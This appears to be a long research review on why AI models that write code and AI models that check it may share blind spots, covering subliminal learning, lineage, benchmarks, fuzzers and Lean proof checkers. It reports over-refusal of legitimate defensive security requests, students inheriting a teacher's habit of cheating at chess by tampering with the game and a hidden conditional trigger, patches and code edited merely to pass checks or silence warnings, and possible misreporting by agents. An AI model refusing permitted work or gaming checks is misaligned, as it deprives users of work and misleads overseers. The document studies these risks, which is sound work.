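In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass on more than the teacher's outputs appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the preference passed between models with the same base but not between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

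Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. In a simplified version, the base model has weights w and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. Suppose a student starts at w and takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. Its weights then change by

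$$\Delta w \approx \eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\,d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \cdot \Delta w \approx \eta\,\lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the step goes in the direction of d. It can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student towards the weights that produce the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J and different initial outputs, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

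Dubiński and colleagues showed that more complicated behaviour can pass between models with the same base. They steered a teacher model to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher learned to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5% of such requests and never for the others. This conditional habit resembles a security blind spot that appears only in certain cases, though none of the traits in these experiments was a coding flaw.

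*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) came closest to isolating which part of a shared history matters. The study used small open models whose developers had published versions with different starting weights, different data or the same data in a different order. Teacher models passed a preference for an animal to student models through number sequences, while matched control students learned from numbers generated without the preference. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and the typical increase among those students.

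| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia models** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **OLMo models** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
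| Different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| **Pythia and OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits passed much more strongly between copies of one model than between any other pair. No single part of their shared history explains this. Sharing only the starting weights increased transfer in the Pythia models but not in the OLMo models, where sharing only the data increased it slightly. Some transfer also occurred between models that shared neither, so transfer doesn't require a common base.

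Results for larger models conflict on whether traits transfer between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports weak transfer from Qwen to Llama. The researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. In both papers, a shared base model at least makes transfer much stronger.

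The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

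Nief and colleagues' findings about context matter more for software. One of their student models named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the standing instructions from its training, but in 13% when given none, close to the 9% rate before training. Builders and reviewers usually run under different instructions, so a trait that both models picked up from the same teacher could appear in one role but not the other.

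### Distillation between companies

Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern when one company distils another's model. A company that wants a good coding model would train it on the teacher's code, not on lists of numbers. If the teacher tends to write invoice routes without the ownership check, many training examples will lack the check, and the student can learn to omit it whatever its starting weights are. Traits also seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, according to two studies that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises.

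If so, models from different vendors could acquire the same flaws through distillation. There is little evidence of this in code, however. None of the experiments described here measured whether a student model repeats its teacher's security flaws, or whether a reviewer distilled from the builder overlooks the builder's flaws. Overlapping errors also can't establish that distillation took place. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models invented some of the same names, but Churilov draws no conclusion about data-sharing from the overlap.

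Related models may also be vulnerable to the same adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered to mislead a model. Ghanem lists this as an expected result of common lineage but gives no measurements. Small edits can mislead a model that reviews code. In a study by Ullah and colleagues that Ghanem cites, renaming parts of a program reversed GPT-4's verdict on it in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions did so in about one in four. Showing that lineage matters would require testing whether edits that mislead one reviewer also mislead related models more often than they mislead unrelated models of similar skill.

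### Alignment and narrower output

The rewards developers use in alignment training could make models more alike. If scorers give higher rewards to one way of building a login page, training will make a model's repeated attempts more similar, and models with similar scorers may converge on the same design. This helps if the design is secure, but if it isn't, another attempt or another model's version is less likely to be a safe alternative.

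The natural way to test whether alignment training contributes to shared errors is to compare a model before and after that training on the same tasks, but none of the studies covered here did this with code. In Goel and colleagues' exam data, similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions, which hints at an effect. But this compares different groups of models, which may also differ in age, size and training data.

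The five models invented packages at similar rates, between 3.6% and 5.0% of all recommendations. Churilov suggests that one possible reason is that companies' post-training methods have become more alike. Similar rates don't imply the same errors, though, and on average two of these models shared only about a fifth of their invented names.

A common grader could reinforce the same specific flaw in different companies' models. If several companies reward code only for working, each company's training would reinforce the invoice route that lacks an ownership check. This follows from how the training works, but none of the studies here tested it by training copies of one base model, some with the same grader and some with different graders, and comparing their flaws.

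### Refusals of defensive work

Alignment also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and security work can look harmful. Testing the invoice route means trying to read another customer's invoices, as an attacker would. If several models refuse the same checks, switching from one to another won't get those checks done.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defended computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of them, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to strengthen a system's defences (43.8%) or analyse malicious software (34.3%), and never refused requests to read logs. They refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user's authority to do the work, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed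 these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The study reports 291 refusals in 2,390 conversations, which implies that it counted one model's answer to each request. It therefore can't show directly whether the models would have refused the same requests. There is an indirect sign of a common pattern, because refusals seem to have depended more on the content of the request than on which company's model answered it. A statistical classifier given only the content predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the identity of the model scored 0.62.

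Campbell and colleagues tested models from 2024 and didn't compare them with versions that had no alignment training. A single company can also make different choices for different models. In Churilov's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or returned no usable code for 1.3% of ordinary programming requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 18.8%.

Unlike a missed flaw, a refusal is visible, so a person can rephrase the request or turn to another tool. That advantage disappears if an automated defender gets a refusal and reports the job as finished, a risk that Campbell and colleagues raise. The pipeline then treats the code as safe even though the check hasn't happened.

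### How strong the causal evidence is

The best-supported cause of shared faults is deliberately planted training data. Souly and colleagues controlled how many harmful documents the training data contained, and models of every size they tested acquired the fault once there were enough.

Model lineage comes next. Tang and colleagues varied it directly and found that traits passed far more strongly between copies of one model than between other pairs. Lineage ranks lower because results differ between experiments and the traits were preferences rather than coding mistakes. The experiments also show what a student model absorbs from its teacher, not whether two related models overlook the same flaws.

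Ordinary overlap in public code ranks third. It probably contributes to recurring flaws and invented names, and the fine-tuning experiment by Spracklen and colleagues shows that training data affect how often such errors occur. But the studies that found the same flaws in many models didn't vary the models' training data, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of task difficulty.

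The evidence that alignment causes shared errors is weaker than the evidence for training or lineage. Refusals depend on the content of a request, and similar graders could plausibly reward the same omissions, but none of these studies changed the alignment procedure and measured whether two models' errors became more alike.

No experiment described here showed a poisoned or distilled source affecting a builder and a verifier at once. Showing this would require two versions of each, one trained on the suspect source and one on a clean substitute, tested in all four combinations. If the source causes joint failure, the affected builder should write more of the flaws learned from the source than the clean builder, and the affected verifier should miss more of them than the clean verifier. The two verifiers should also do about equally well on unrelated flaws, because otherwise the source may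 simply have made the affected one a worse reviewer.

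## Evidence from tools and software in use

Competitions, benchmarks of real vulnerabilities and incident records cover far more code than laboratory experiments, but with less control. Many can show whether several verifiers miss the same flaws. Very few identify both the model that wrote the flawed code and the model that checked it, which is necessary to test whether a builder and verifier share blind spots.

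### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours looking for and repairing flaws in open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, a figure that *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later raised to 25.

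The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand and based them on past vulnerabilities, so the final can't show whether verifiers tend to miss flaws written by a related model.

A system scored a find only if it produced an input that made the program fail, usually by crashing. The finds per team in the table are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, gives the same figure for its own system. The table shows the models that DARPA's programme manager listed as each team's top three (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

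| Team | Flaws found | Most-used models | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 34 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini | $11,500 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 28 | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2,900 |
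| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | $600 |

The finds add up to 203, so on average nearly four teams found each of the 54 flaws. If the teams had failed independently, the expected number of flaws that all seven missed would have been

$$63 \times \frac{20}{63} \times \frac{35}{63} \times \frac{29}{63} \times \frac{35}{63} \times \frac{35}{63} \times \frac{22}{63} \times \frac{62}{63} \approx 0.5$$

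The actual number was nine, about 17 times as many. (This assumes that the counts in the table include only planted flaws.)

### Why the teams missed the same flaws

Every model in the table came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so shared models are an obvious possible cause of correlated errors. Shared tools are another. All the teams ran fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and check for crashes, and most also used static analysers such as CodeQL.

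The 42-b3yond-6ug system relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. It found almost as many flaws as Team Atlanta's system while spending less than a twentieth as much on models. Language models did help, since the teams' systems found 22 flaws that Zhang and colleagues' own fuzzing runs missed. But much of the overlap in the flaws the teams found could come from the fuzzers.

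Zhang and colleagues describe six of the nine flaws that every team missed. Four were in pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, where one shallow flaw kept making the program time out and blocked the search for deeper ones. The other two were in curl, a data-transfer tool, and only an input that had gone through encryption or similar transformations could trigger them. Language models kept miscalculating these transformations, which does look like a weakness that several models share.

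The two curl flaws may still have been easy to see in the code. They appear to be among three that curl's maintainer examined in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) and considered straightforward. A system that noticed such a flaw but couldn't build the encrypted input would have scored nothing, even though noticing it would be enough for a defender who only needs to report the flaw.

Some joint failures were unrelated to the systems' ability to find flaws. One challenge, based on the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues think it probably stalled both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. Both then missed later flaws, which would appear as correlated error in a table of results.

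### Patches that passed every automatic check

Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and one from Team Atlanta's system, repair the contest's planted flaws outside the competition. The agents produced 110 patches that passed all the automatic checks, but people who read them found that 46 (42%) were wrong. Some patches stopped a crash without removing its cause, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could repeat. One patch to an image library made it produce the wrong colours along edges.

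A language model wrote these patches, but the checks ran the program instead of relying on a model's judgment, so shared training can't explain why the faulty patches passed. The checks confirmed that the crash was gone and that existing tests still passed, but those tests didn't cover everything the program was supposed to do. Any study of two related models has to allow for such failures, because they would also occur with an unrelated verifier.

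### Ten models on 95 known vulnerabilities

More recent studies compare models directly on the same code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could find 95 published vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects. Each model scanned the relevant files four times. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the vulnerabilities, and the weakest found 38.

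The middle row of the table below is calculated from the models' overall success rates. The last row is a rough calculation that treats each programming language separately and gives every model the median success rate for that language (81% for JavaScript, 63% for PHP and 31% for C).

| | Found by all ten models | Found by none |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 21 | 11 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 0.2 | 0.03 |
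| Expected, allowing for language | about 3 | about 1 |

Programming language alone explains a good part of the overlap. The rest could come from other differences in difficulty, such as file size, since the models did worse on larger files even when all the files were in C. It could also come from shared training, or from the instructions and review steps that all ten models used.

Using different models helped only a little. Four scans by GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 vulnerabilities, while one scan by each of the four best models found 68 on average. If those four models had missed vulnerabilities independently, they would have found about 85, based on how many a single scan finds. Mixing models was cheaper. Twelve scans divided among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the four Luna scans cost $128.

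The benchmark probably understates how often models miss the same flaws, because it includes only vulnerabilities found by the AI analyser of AISLE, the researchers' employer.

### When only one model finds a flaw

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 models twice each on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public, and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 (60%) over its two scans, and 38 flaws (14%) were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that the models complement each other and that good coverage requires combining them.

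That advice is sound, but the 38 flaws that only one model found are also a sign of correlated misses. In a single scan, the models found between 4% and 46% of the 265 flaws. If the 24 models had failed independently at those rates, several would have found nearly every flaw, and only about one flaw, rather than 38, would have been found by a single model. The study's full collection also includes 65 confirmed findings, some of them ordinary bugs, that none of the 48 scans reported.

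Part of the difference between models is chance. Two scans by the same model had a Jaccard overlap of 0.35 to 0.83. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) saw the same instability in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* when they ran each scan five times. Of 161 reports that didn't match any finding from their company's scanner, 80 appeared in just one of the five scans. Reports that did match were much more stable, and some of the unmatched ones may have been false alarms.

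The models in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study also ran in different harnesses, which partly account for the differences between their results. But they all received the same detailed instructions, which listed types of flaw to look for, including the one in the invoice route. GLM-5.1 found an average of 71.5 flaws with these instructions, compared with 30.5 with a minimal prompt. Shared instructions can therefore help several models find the same flaws, and presumably lead them to miss the same ones where the list is incomplete.

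The study also had each model judge its own reports of flaws in a separate session. The models rejected 1,232 reports, but later review found that 680 of them were correct. Many were duplicates of flaws the model had kept elsewhere. With duplicates removed, the models had rejected about 10% of their valid finds. In this task, the models were often too strict with their own reports, whereas favouring their own work would have led them to accept too many. This may not hold when models judge code they wrote.

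### Reviewers of new code, and human bug finders

Combining models helps less when the search is narrower. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on vulnerabilities introduced by code changes. The best four each found about three quarters of them. If their failures were independent, three such agents would together miss 1.6% (0.25³), but the top three missed about 10%. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four.

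The evidence above does not show whether the flaws that models miss are also hard for people to find. *PROBE* (2026) provides some evidence by comparing what agents found with bugs that software maintainers had fixed. In a typical category of bug, the share that one run of GPT-5.6 Luna recovered was 6.3 times as high for another Luna run's findings as for the maintainers' bugs.

Other models also tended to find and miss the same bugs as Luna. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug from the maintainers' list that Luna missed in all nine runs, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found in all nine. If the models' finds had been random within each category, both chances would have been between 12% and 17%.

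Models agree with one another on which bugs to report much more than they agree with people. This fits the idea that models share blind spots that people don't have. But maintainers often learn about bugs from users' complaints or failing tests, whereas the agents were looking for them, and groups that search in different ways will find different bugs whatever their training. A fairer test would have people and models examine the same code in the same way.

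### One supplier for several roles

In the AI Cyber Challenge, about 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google had donated as much credit as each of them. Trail of Bits spent nearly all of its model budget with Anthropic, so an Anthropic outage could have disrupted its search for bugs and its repairs at the same time. Five teams used a program called LiteLLM to reach several suppliers. LiteLLM makes it easier to switch suppliers during an outage, but it is also another component that all five teams share.

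These figures describe one contest in 2025, not the wider market. By 2026 there were more capable alternatives, and several of the models that did best in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study came from Chinese companies.

Unlike an outage, a change in a model can go unnoticed. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested two dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The later one found 50 security flaws per scan, down from 69, while the share of its reports that were wrong or unconfirmed fell from 26.3% to 5.5%. If a company's AI reviewer switched to the later version, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more flaws, even though nobody at the company had changed anything. If the AI that builds the software used the same model, the way it writes code could change on the same day.

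The same dependency can also benefit a customer. In the study of code review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed with the same harness and amount of reasoning, and missed only four that the older model had found. A company that uses one supplier for building, defending and testing gets an improvement like this in every role as soon as it upgrades, whereas a company with three suppliers has to wait for each of them to fix the same weakness.

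Using models from different suppliers can also mean using a weaker verifier. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best of seven models found 116 distinct bugs and the next best found 56. A company that ruled out the best model because it came from the builder's supplier would find fewer than half as many bugs, unless the best model was especially likely to miss the builder's flaws.

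The case for a common supplier is strongest for weaknesses the supplier already knows about. A common supplier doesn't help with a blind spot nobody has noticed, and a blind spot shared by the models that build, defend and test the software is less likely to be noticed. Updating the model also doesn't change existing code. If an older version omitted the ownership check from a thousand invoice routes, someone still has to find and fix those routes.

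### Flaws in released software

A code generator can make the same mistake in many customers' applications. The vulnerability record CVE-2025-48757 concerns missing database access rules in applications built with Lovable, a service that generates web applications from written requests. As with the invoice route, the missing rules specify who may see which data.

This is evidence of correlated errors between applications from one builder. It would be evidence of a joint failure between builder and verifier only if an AI check had also passed the applications. Even then, the check's limited scope might explain the failure without any shared source. For example, a scanner that checks only that access rules exist would pass an application whose rules let everyone in, whichever company made the scanner.

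Vulnerabilities that AI finds are easier to count than those it writes, because the finder usually wants credit. AISLE's public list, for example, had reached 287 vulnerabilities in 78 projects by July 2026. To attribute a flaw to an AI builder, someone has to trace the fix back to the change that introduced the flaw, then look for a sign that an AI tool wrote that change. Many coding agents leave no such sign, as Khosravani and Mockus noted, so a count made this way is a minimum. Comparing the safety of AI-written and human code would also require knowing how much of each there is.

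Records of known flaws leave out the most important cases, those that the builder introduces and every verifier misses, until somebody else finds them. If the people searching released software use the same models as its reviewers, the flaws those models overlook will be the last to be found. A low number of recorded joint failures could therefore mean either that such failures are rare or that nobody has searched with different enough methods.

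When a flaw is found, the incident report seldom identifies the model that reviewed the code. A researcher would also need to know whether someone ignored a warning from that model.

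## Checks that do not come from a language model

A second language model used as a verifier is only partly independent of the builder, since both models learned from much the same text. Tools that follow fixed rules, run the program or check a proof don't rely on what a model has learned to expect, so they can catch a flaw even when the code looks normal. Ghanem considers such tools independent of the builder for the flaws they cover, and sees limited coverage as their weakness. People can judge matters that no tool covers, but they lose their independence more easily.

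### How each kind of tool reaches a verdict

- Static analysers read code without running it and compare it with fixed rules. Semgrep matches patterns, such as a call to a function that is known to be unsafe. CodeQL can also follow a visitor's input through several functions to a dangerous operation. Both cover flaws with a recognisable form. A wrong authorisation rule has no such form, because the same line is correct in one application and wrong in another.
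- Memory sanitisers add checks to a program so that it stops when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. The verdict depends on memory addresses, so a familiar-looking line gets no benefit of the doubt. A sanitiser reports only errors that occur while the program runs, and the invoice route uses memory correctly.
- Fuzzers keep the varied inputs that reach new parts of a program's code, and vary those again. With a sanitiser attached, a silent memory error becomes a crash that the fuzzer can record. Returning the wrong customer's invoice doesn't cause a crash.
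- Proof checkers take a formal statement and a proof, and verify that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. They can cover any property that someone manages to state and prove, including ownership of invoices, but they can't tell whether it is the property people need. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, also assumes that the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code work correctly.

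Someone could make a fuzzer catch the invoice flaw by writing a test program that logs in as one customer, requests other customers' invoices, and crashes on purpose if it receives one. But that person would first have to know that invoices are private.

### What fixed rules find in AI-written code

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, on Python programs written by three models. They chose three benchmarks to represent different conditions. Flaws in SecEvalPlus seldom have a pattern that a rule can match. BaxBench tasks require a network setting that Semgrep warns against. RiskyPy contains only tasks for which an analyser had already flagged a model's solution. The table covers the working programs by the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The table's last column is calculated from the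 published rates.

| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62% | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41% | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 45% | 94% | 86% |

The analysers either missed nearly all the insecure programs or flagged secure programs almost as often as insecure ones. A check that flagged programs at random would also be independent of the builder, so independence alone doesn't make a check useful. The RiskyPy figures are less certain because a language model was used to label those programs as secure or insecure, while the other two benchmarks used security tests and real attacks.

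Fixed rules can also miss flaws that a model recognises. Blain and Noiseux ran several analysers on 90 AI-written programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. Semgrep caught two, both through a rule about an unrelated function, and CodeQL caught none. When asked to review their own vulnerable programs, the models had recognised most of them as vulnerable. The solver, like the analysers, doesn't use learned expectations. It found every flaw in the set, but the researchers had chosen the set by what it could prove. Teams therefore need to match the tool to the type of flaw.

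*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared a language model with the free edition of Semgrep, a static analyser, on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability. The model found three of the vulnerabilities, though not on every run. Semgrep found none of them but raised 19 other issues. The study suggests that the two approaches complement each other, but it shows only that a model can add to an analyser's results, because it is unclear how many of the 19 issues were real flaws. The evidence for combining models with fuzzers is better, since systems that used both in the AI Cyber Challenge found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

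### A proof that nobody had to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

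In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. The kernel verifies that the object has that type, so how convincing the argument looks does not affect the result.

A critic, Nielsen, noticed that one geometric condition in the proof is defined as "true" and concluded that the whole proof was empty. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, compiled all 175,187 files, which took 52 hours, and confirmed that the proof passes through this condition. But a valid derivation remains valid even if some of its intermediate steps are trivial. Schiller also found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

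If the checking software works, the kernel's verdict guarantees that the formal statement follows from those axioms. Someone still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. That was fairly easy here because the statement is short: every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4 and so on, has real part 1/2. It also comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's statement exactly.

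Few software specifications are this short, or this well known before the builder starts work.

### Proving the wrong statement

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a small example of a faulty statement: a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A faulty statement is harder to notice when it is true and easier to prove than the intended one.

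In the invoice application, let i be an invoice and v a visitor. Someone could ask for a proof of either of these properties:

$$\text{returned}(i,v) \Rightarrow \text{loggedIn}(v)$$

$$\text{returned}(i,v) \Rightarrow \text{owner}(i) = \text{account}(v)$$

Only the second property rules out the flaw. The flawed route satisfies the first for every possible request, so a checker would accept a correct proof that it does.

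Lean code doesn't always match the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof. If they are right, the Lean theorem is still proved, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

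When a model writes both a theorem's statement and its proof, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Axiom Math's AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November, Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement was right was the system's proof of it. The proof is evidence because a careless error often makes a statement false, as in the Fermat example, and a false statement should have no proof. It gives less protection against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

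A model can find some gaps in a specification if it reads the specification before the code. Sion and April (2026) tested this in *Who Verifies the Builder?* with a service whose users may read only their own documents. They deliberately left five points open in its specification. A Claude model that read the specification first raised two of these points in most runs, but it never raised them when it saw the code from the start. A GPT-5.5 verifier never raised them, even when it read the specification first. No model asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. Whoever is responsible for the service has to decide that, and a proof checker can then enforce the decision.

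### Checkers with related code

Proof checkers are programs, so they have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The official Lean kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the kernel's code, so checkers, like models, can have a common lineage.

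The false proof was built to exploit both the kernel's bug and nanoda's. In random use, two unrelated bugs would almost never affect the same proof. The probability models average over the cases that arise in ordinary work, but someone trying to fool two checkers looks for the cases where both fail. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

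Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. In *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, Molnár (2026) ran the full set on a shorter version of the Riemann proof, about 76,000 lines long. Checking took under four hours on eight processor cores, and seven checker runs accepted the proof. But two of those runs used nanoda, two used related versions of the official kernel, and one used con-ron, a translation of another checker, con-leche. The seven runs therefore represent roughly four lines of development.

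Claude wrote con-leche, so the same model family produced the proof and one of its checkers. This matters less than it seems because the official kernel checked a separate proof about con-leche's method. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, proved that the method accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that set theory is consistent. The kernel's check did not depend on Claude's judgment, so if Claude had made a mistake in the method, that proof should have failed.

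Models can also run the checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to do this on the day of release. An agent could misreport a result, but dozens of people compiled the proof themselves and got the same exported file.

### How a model's influence gets back in

A fuzzer can't test a software library until someone writes a harness, a short program that turns the fuzzer's raw data into calls to the library's functions. The harness determines which functions the fuzzer reaches, and a mistake in it can cause crashes that don't come from a bug in the library. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 586 harnesses in regular use and found 53 violations of their quality rules. Maintainers confirmed 45 of them. Repairing the harnesses exposed two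 library bugs, including one more than 25 years old in the encryption library OpenSSL.

Sheng and colleagues also built a system in which a model writes the harnesses. On 100 test cases, these ran about as much of the libraries' code as harnesses written by people. The model also proposes which features to test. The fuzzer detects crashes without relying on the model, but it never tests a feature that the model overlooks because the code looks harmless. The experiment compared coverage and didn't test whether models write weaker harnesses for code written by models from their own family.

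Rules that a model writes for an analyser carry the same risk. A model that treats invoices as shared documents would probably not write a rule requiring an ownership check, and the analyser would then apply that assumption to every route. This is an inference, since none of the studies above compared model-written rules with human-written ones.

An analyser's report also becomes less informative when the builder changes the code in response to its warnings. Suppose an analyser can detect 60 of the 100 flaws in a builder's programs. If the builder sees the warnings and fixes those 60, the analyser will miss all 40 that remain. Users are still better off than with no analyser, but a clean report no longer helps them tell flawed programs from sound ones. It is worse if the builder only changes the code until the warning disappears, without fixing the flaw.

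Lunghi and colleagues measured this by running Semgrep after each line that a model wrote. When Semgrep raised a warning, their software removed the line and passed the warning to the model. On RiskyPy, the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and raised no warnings rose from 10% to 57%. The share that worked and were secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%, so judging security by Semgrep's warnings would have made the improvement look about four times as large. Models also followed warnings that contradicted the task. On BaxBench, they removed a network setting that the task required in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave the task priority.

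### Human reviewers

People learn differently than models do, but reading a model's work can make their errors more like the model's. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than programmers without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem concludes that the programmers with the assistant had adopted its assumptions. That is plausible, but they were writing code rather than reviewing it, and the assistant may simply have given them worse code than they would have written themselves.

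More recent evidence shows that people reviewing AI-written code can apply quite different standards. To validate a model used as a judge, Lunghi and colleagues had two experienced engineers separately assess 50 AI-written programs. One considered 20 insecure and the other 33, with 18 in common. The engineers agreed with each other on 66% of the programs, while the model agreed with them on 74% and 72%. These figures can't show who missed more flaws, because there was no independent record of which programs were insecure. But human reviewers do add something when automatic checks are weak. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, they caught many faulty patches that had passed every automatic check.

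A hypothetical example shows why the order of review matters. Suppose a model reviewer misses 20 of 100 flaws, and a flaw counts as caught if either the model or a person reports it. A person who works alone misses 30 flaws, including 6 of the model's 20, so 6 escape both reviewers. A person who reads the model's report first confirms 76 of the 80 flaws it lists, but looks less carefully for others and misses 12 of the remaining 20. This person misses only 16 flaws in total, but 12 escape both reviewers, twice as many as when the person works alone.

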